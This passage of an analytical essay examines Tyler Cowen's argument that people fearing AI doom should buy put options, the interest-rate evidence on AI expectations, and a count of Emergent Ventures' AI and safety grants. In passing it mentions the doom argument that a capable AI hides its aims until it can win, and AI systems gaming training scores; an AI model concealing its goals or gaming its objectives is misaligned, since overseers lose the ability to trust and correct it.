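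This calculation doesn't use the chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is 30%, but that there would be no warning, should expect to lose money on put options, while someone who thinks it is 1% might buy them because they fear AI cyberattacks.

Most insurance loses money on average, however, and people sensibly buy it because they need money more after a disaster. If a crisis would make an extra dollar worth twice as much to the worrier as it is now, the puts are worth buying once the yearly chance of a crisis reaches about 2.5%. The case is stronger if AI would make the worrier rich without a crisis, since they would then hardly miss the $10,000. But if the crisis closes the exchanges or bankrupts whoever sold the puts, the insurance is worth much less.

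How affordable the bet is also depends on the buyer's wealth. Spending $10,000 a year uses half a percent of the wealth of someone with $2 million, but 10% of the savings of a young researcher with $100,000, which is more than shares return in a typical year. Cowen's 2024 advice to spend "a small pct. of your wealth" was better than recommending a fixed sum.

### A boom first, or no warning at all

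Cowen was replying in August to the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it kills everyone. Shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Chivers puts most of his probability on these two outcomes, the first and last rows of the table. Cowen replied by adding the middle row, a visible crisis. This counters Chivers only if such a crisis is likely enough to justify the premium, and Cowen did not estimate that likelihood.

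The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic for the shares. Some recommend large bets on a rapid rise in the whole market. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it might kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. On this view, the investors who disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias still found it "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their position looks so much like optimism.

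Cowen had already rejected that kind of answer. He wrote that long positions are "easy bets" because shares tend to give a normal return even to people who are totally wrong. He is right that owning Nvidia can't distinguish a worrier from an optimist, but for the same reason it isn't a sign that a worrier is insincere. A person who expects AI to produce either a boom or a disaster could buy both puts and contracts that pay if shares soar, which would match that belief more closely than puts alone.

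*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints part of another reply, a portfolio model from the blog Model Thinking. In the model, an investor divides money between a safe bond, an AI share and an ordinary share. A high chance of doom makes the investor want to spend sooner, as impatience would, but it doesn't change the best mix of investments, because the model holds each share's average return and risk constant from year to year. It therefore leaves out the crash that Cowen has in mind, in which shares fall because other people have begun to see the danger.

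Some worriers say that there will be no such moment. One wrote on Twitter that by the time any humans start to worry about a takeover, AIs will already control all infrastructure. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* that the writer was already a worried human. It would be odd, he argued, if problems multiplied in public, for instance through cyberattacks, and nobody else caught on. He also pointed out that anyone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has not had to consume less. (That is true of money that would have stayed in savings, but a person who expects to die soon might prefer to spend it.)

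AI can frighten investors. In February 2026 a small research firm, Citrini, published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% and sets off a financial crisis. The post "briefly shook Wall Street", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first caused partly by a work of fiction. Cowen dismissed the scenario as "incorrect right off the bat". Still, the episode helps his argument, because it suggests that the market would also fall over a real crisis.

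It doesn't refute the writer on Twitter, though. In the standard argument for doom, a capable system hides its aims until it can win, so someone who believes the argument can consistently expect no warning. But that person avoids the bet by making a prediction that hardly anything could confirm in advance, so Cowen's complaint about the lack of testable models fully applies.

### Paying for years of protection

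Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Cowen in 2018, raised further objections, including that investors might not know which shares to short or when. Cowen thought both easy to refute. He said that if you can't tell which shares would suffer, the risk isn't very systemic. He also said that if you expect calamities within ten years and the evidence is growing, you should buy some puts, and they needn't last the whole ten years.

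An index put removes the need to pick companies, but an index need not fall when everyone is in danger. If AI firms earn enormous profits while people gradually lose control, share prices could keep rising. Timing is also harder than Cowen allows. In the example above, if the crisis comes in year 10, a worrier who has renewed the puts every year has spent $100,000 to receive $200,000. If it comes after year 20, the worrier has lost money. Waiting for clearer evidence doesn't solve this, because other investors will see it too and put prices will rise.

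Longer-lasting hedges are expensive. One worrier looked for a hedge against a disaster 4 to 20 years away and found nothing suitable. A fund that gains when markets become turbulent had lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and the Covid crash only brought it back to its level of about three and a half years earlier. Even people who are right about AI struggle to profit from it. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 155* that it's really hard to beat owning the companies that will make a lot of money, because the market so often moves the wrong way on news he already knew.

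### What interest rates can show

Cowen has also relied on a broader market signal. In January 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), he promoted an essay by three economists he admires. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version:

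real interest rate ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

The interest rate is 3% when impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and growth is 2%. If investors expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. It also rises to 11% if they expect growth to stay at 2% but see an 8% chance of extinction each year. Actual rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

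We therefore could not tell from high rates whether investors expected a boom or the end of the world. Low rates are evidence against both if better-informed investors can correct the price. Critics doubt that they can, because a bet on short timelines may pay off only when the winner is dead or so rich that the money hardly matters, unless other investors change their minds sooner. Someone who foresees this will spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move world interest rates. Cowen's forecast fits low rates well, since growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would add only half a percentage point to interest rates in this example.

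His remark about "zero support" has the same limitation. Nobody can profit from foreseeing a sudden extinction, so share prices would be much the same whether or not it was coming. Prices are better evidence about a visible crisis, because someone could profit from foreseeing it.

### What a refusal to buy reveals

Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they know that AI "really won't be that bad after all". He has also suggested that the fear holds their social group together. He may be right about some of them, but people often fail to insure against dangers they believe in. Most California homeowners have no earthquake insurance, though few doubt that there will be earthquakes. A worrier may also have no savings to protect, or expect a boom followed by a sudden end.

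Buying puts wouldn't prove much either, because they pay out in any severe crash, including the bursting of an AI bubble, a possibility Cowen doesn't dismiss. Someone who thinks AI is overrated has a better reason to buy them than Chivers does. Stopping pension contributions, or giving up a good salary to work on alignment, is better evidence that a person believes in doom.

The challenge does apply to people who have ample savings, publicly predict an obvious AI disaster within a few years, and hold nothing that would gain from one. They should buy some puts or explain why not. If they did neither, that would be evidence about their sincerity or grasp of finance, but not about whether AI is dangerous.

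## What Emergent Ventures has funded in AI

Cowen judges people who worry about AI doom by what they do with their money, and he can be judged the same way. The only direct evidence from him is a sentence in his 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution. After expressing support for constructive work on alignment, he wrote, "I have even funded some of this work through Emergent Ventures," but he named no grants. The word "even" suggests that he expected readers to be surprised.

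### The grants he may have meant

The most likely candidate is Marius Hobbhahn, then in Tübingen, Germany. Eleven months before the essay, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort* (2022) listed him for "AI safety and for writings on many other topics as well". In July 2022 an AI safety fund gave him $30,103 for nine months of research alongside his PhD, according to its grant page, *Marius Hobbhahn*. He went on to found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their inner workings. Cowen backed him early, but a second funder followed three months later, so nobody can say how much the first grant mattered.

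The same list includes Ben Smith of the University of Oregon, for a project on "multi-objective reinforcement learning", in which a system learns to balance several goals instead of maximising one. This could well count as alignment work, since the paper-clip machine does its damage by maximising one goal, but it isn't listed as such. Gavin Leech, who was doing a PhD in AI, won general career support in September 2021. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, sixteenth cohort* (2021) gives four of his interests, including using reinforcement learning to study Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target, as when an AI system games its training score.

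So "some of this work" was probably one to three grants, out of more than 200 by then. That is enough to make Cowen's sentence true, but too few to be a programme.

### The AI tranche

In April 2022 Cowen also opened a tranche of grants for AI, with money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI for Emergent Ventures*, the aim was to find AI researchers and talent around the world, "especially in emerging economies". Cowen thought that credential requirements, slow reviews and ageism discouraged these people from seeking support. Applicants filled in the usual form and explained how their project related to AI. The announcement did not call for safety work or exclude it.

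Some people who worry about existential risk argued over whether to publicise the fund. One objected that a fund to foster AI researchers sounded like the exact opposite of what they wanted, because it might speed up AI. Another replied that Cowen would spend the money anyway, so each grant to a safety researcher would leave less for people making AI more capable. The second person also thought Cowen had become more convinced of the risk, though still much less than they were.

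The reply is sound advice for applicants, since the announcement said that funds were limited. But it doesn't answer the objection, because safety researchers could improve how the tranche was spent even if the world would have been safer without the tranche.

The main lists of winners don't identify anyone funded by this tranche. The 19th cohort was announced in the same month, and five of its 14 grants were for AI, an unusually high share at the time. But those five winners were living in Germany, Ireland and the United States, which are not emerging economies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whom the Schmidt money supported or whether it sped anything up.

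### Counting the grants

Cowen usually lists each winner with a name, a place and half a line of description. *The full atlas*, an unofficial directory by Emergent Atlas, collects the first 53 main cohorts, and Cowen's posts supply the rest up to the 59th, in September 2026. In the table below, a grant counts as AI if its description names AI or a form of it, such as machine learning, language models or agents. Robots and self-driving cars don't count on their own. Joint winners count once. The table leaves out the separate lists for India and for Africa and the Caribbean because Cowen credits other people with running those programmes.

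| Announced | All grants | AI grants | Using AI as a tool | Building or learning AI | AI policy, forecasting and social effects | Evaluation, alignment and protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 (cohorts 1–23) | 236 | 16 (7%) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 (cohorts 24–30) | 122 | 14 (11%) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024–September 2026 (cohorts 31–59) | 450 | 102 (23%) | 45 | 33 | 16 | 8 |

The year 2023 has its own row because Cowen announces grants some time after he makes them, so he may have approved many of the grants announced that year before he published the essay in March.

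AI's share of the grants more than tripled. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, a programme with many ambitious teenagers would have received many more AI proposals whatever Cowen thought about the risk of human extinction. The largest part of the growth, though less than half, was in ordinary uses such as detecting skin cancer, reading legal codes and managing a calendar.

Only the last column bears on Cowen's scepticism, and it barely changed. Such grants were 1.3% of the total before 2023 and 1.8% from 2024. The earlier rate would have produced about six in the later period, and there were eight, a difference too small to support a theory.

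The comparison is also very sensitive to a few doubtful cases. The early figure of three includes Leech and Smith. The later figure of eight includes Adria Moret, whom Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 45th cohort* (2025) lists for work to make language models "understand animal welfare better". That is alignment if the word covers teaching a model what to care about. Here is what happens without those three:

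| Safety grants as a share of | 2018–2022 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants, doubtful cases included | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| All grants, doubtful cases excluded | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| AI grants, doubtful cases included | 19% | 8% |
| AI grants, doubtful cases excluded | 6% | 7% |

The same grant lists can be used to show that safety's share of Cowen's AI grants fell by more than half after he wrote the essay, or that its share of all his grants quadrupled. Both results depend on how two or three people are classified.

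A single cohort is even weaker evidence, because the share of AI grants can change sharply from one to the next. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 49th cohort* (2025) lists one AI grant out of 15, on the history of Chinese economic growth. The next list, *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort*, has six AI grants out of 11, none of them about safety.

Descriptions of half a line can also leave a grant's purpose unclear. Kevin Zhu of Palo Alto won a grant for "AI and child protection", which could mean protecting children with AI or from it. The table counts it as a tool. The lists also give no amounts, so a grant to a research organisation counts the same as a plane ticket for a 16-year-old.

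### The safety grants after the essay

None of the 808 descriptions mentions AI alignment. Only four use the words "AI safety", and three of those came after the essay.

Two of the three are in the 34th cohort, in 2024: Kaavya Kumar, a 16-year-old in Singapore, and Ivan Zhang of San Francisco. Marginal Revolution's only description for each is "AI safety", a phrase that had not appeared in a main list for about two years. That gap began almost a year before Cowen published his essay, so the essay cannot have started it.

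The third went to Jaime Sevilla and the research group he heads, Epoch AI, which tracks how fast AI is advancing. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 41st cohort* (2025) describes the work as "AI safety and measurement". The same list includes a grant for "measuring AI progress" to the Arc Prize, which sets puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. The 40th cohort included Parker Whitfill, an economics PhD student at MIT, for evaluations of different AI systems.

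Wilhelm Hedenskog, an 18-year-old in Gothenburg, won a grant for "AI evaluations" in the 56th cohort, which Cowen announced on Marginal Revolution in July 2026. Evaluations can test whether a model will deceive its users, help make a weapon, or do accounting well, and Cowen didn't specify in the announcement which kind Hedenskog does. The next cohort includes a clearer case of work on protection. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 57th cohort* (2026) lists Emirhan Demir and Çınar Yıldırım, from the Istanbul area, for "protection against AI agents".

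Four of the eight later grants are for measuring AI systems. This fits Cowen's complaint that people worried about AI doom have no model that anyone can test. Measurement is also useful to anyone who wants to know how capable the systems are, including the companies building them, so we can infer little from a measurement grant about how much danger its funder expects.

### Policy, forecasting and progress

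Grants on AI policy and social effects rose from three a year in 2024 and 2025 to ten in the first nine months of 2026. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of Brussels won one for a project called "Preparing Europe for Transformative AI". The grant appeared in July 2026, the same month Cowen signed the economists' letter on preparing for AI. Such preparation may cover extinction risks or only jobs and industry.

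The group also includes Anton Leicht of Berlin, listed for AI policy research in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 46th cohort*, and Randy Chang, who has a grant for "AI policy writings" in *Emergent Ventures winners, 55th cohort* (2026). Nik Verma of Chicago won a grant in the 57th cohort to work on a legal framework for AI agents. Some of the other grantees are closer to Cowen's own field, economics. For example, *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* lists Joe Hazell of the London School of Economics for "AI and macroeconomics".

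Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, 37th cohort* describes the project of Tobi Shevlane, of Oxford, as "AI and prediction of real world events". Shevlane had earlier led a paper at Google DeepMind on testing AI models for extreme risks, so classifying grants by their recipients' past work might put this one under safety, even though the project is about forecasting. The project is also slightly at odds with radical agnosticism, although that view allows for short-term forecasts.

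Maarten Boudry of Brussels won a grant to write a book "on who is really for progress, or not", according to Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 53rd cohort*. The book could easily criticise people who want to slow AI down, and if it does, Cowen will have paid for an argument he agrees with. But the description doesn't mention AI, so the table omits the grant. The many projects Cowen has funded on progress in general, including centres, conferences and magazines, are a better guide to his enthusiasms than anything in the AI columns.

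### Winners who disagree with him

Mowshowitz, one of Cowen's most persistent critics, won an Emergent Ventures grant about a year before he wrote the long reply to the 2023 essay. The Atlas directory lists him in the 18th cohort, early in 2022, for developing his career as an "idea generator and public intellectual".

The grant didn't depend on agreement about AI, and it probably had little to do with AI. The same is true of the grants to three winners from 2021. Trevor Chow was studying economics and monetary policy, Zach Mazlish had just graduated in philosophy, and Basil Halperin was a graduate student in economics. In 2023 they published the essay on interest rates that Cowen promoted. Open Philanthropy, which had funded a great deal of work on AI risk, gave the essay one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest for arguments about AI. Cowen chose the three about two years before they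 wrote the essay, so it would be a stretch to say that he had funded scepticism.

Leopold Aschenbrenner may be another early winner. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness. AI Prophecy Index's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an unofficial profile, says he received an Emergent Ventures grant at 17, which would have been around 2019, but doesn't give the grant's purpose. The directory doesn't list him by name in the main cohorts, although it has several anonymous entries. If the profile is right, Cowen backed a talented teenager several years before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, so the grant isn't evidence of a policy on alignment.

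### What Cowen turned down

Cowen announces only winners and doesn't publish his refusals or the number of applications on each subject, so the record doesn't show what he declined. None of his announcements excludes work on AI safety.

The number of people who applied for safety work matters more than any of the percentages above. Suppose he still accepts about one applicant in ten, as he did in 2020, and that eight people won grants for safety work from 2024 onwards. If 80 applied, he treated them like everyone else. If 400 applied, their chance was 2%, a fifth of the usual rate, and something made him less willing to fund them. The published lists would look the same in either case.

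Even a low success rate wouldn't prove that scepticism was the reason, because Cowen also turns down good projects that could find money elsewhere, as Hobbhahn did. Separating the two motives would require comparing his decisions on safety proposals with those on equally good proposals in another well-funded field, and only Cowen has the files to do that.

### How his views could still matter

Cowen's opinions could affect the grants by discouraging people from applying. A researcher who had read that believers in AI doom were talking themselves into an illusion might not apply. The lists of winners offer slight evidence against a complete break between Cowen and safety researchers, since they kept winning grants, and in 2025 he paid for a 16-year-old to attend a rationality meeting, the sort of event where people talk about AI risk. But many more people work on AI safety now than in 2021.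 If their share of applicants had grown with the field, their share of winners might have grown too, and it hardly did. That could be because they stopped applying, because he chose fewer of them, or because other funders funded them first.

Cowen's grants are the clearest sign of his outlook. From 2024 he made 33 grants to people building AI or learning how to, including one for foundation models that learn from raw experimental data and several for AI agents. A director who expected AI to kill everyone would surely have refused some of these, so Cowen's scepticism probably affects the programme by letting him fund capabilities without much worry. We can't measure the size of this effect, because most funders don't believe in AI doom either, and many would have made the same grants. Most of the winners are also students with small projects, who are unlikely to change how fast the leading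 companies move.

Donors have a more visible influence. A gift paid for a Taiwan programme, and Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 51st cohort* (2026) names Yonatan Ben Shimon as the sponsor of two archaeology grants. Other tranches support science education and science communication. The one AI tranche went to talent in emerging economies, and Cowen has announced none for AI safety. Perhaps no donor has offered to fund one, since donors who care about safety can give to specialist funds with expert staff. If a donor did offer, we would learn a good deal from whether Cowen accepted.

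The regional programmes can also fund subjects that Cowen might not choose himself. In 2024 the Africa and Caribbean programme, which Rasheed Griffith leads, funded Joshua Walcott, a politics lecturer from Trinidad, to research "existential risk and Caribbean geopolitics". No description in the main cohorts uses the phrase "existential risk".

Cowen's public praise may matter too, because his readers are his applicants. When he promotes an essay on interest rates or calls for a formal model of AI doom, he tells them what kind of work impresses him, and a young economist could reasonably turn that into a proposal. In 2023 he also told them that he supported alignment work and had paid for some. Safety researchers who believed him had good reason to apply, and at least a few seem to have done so.
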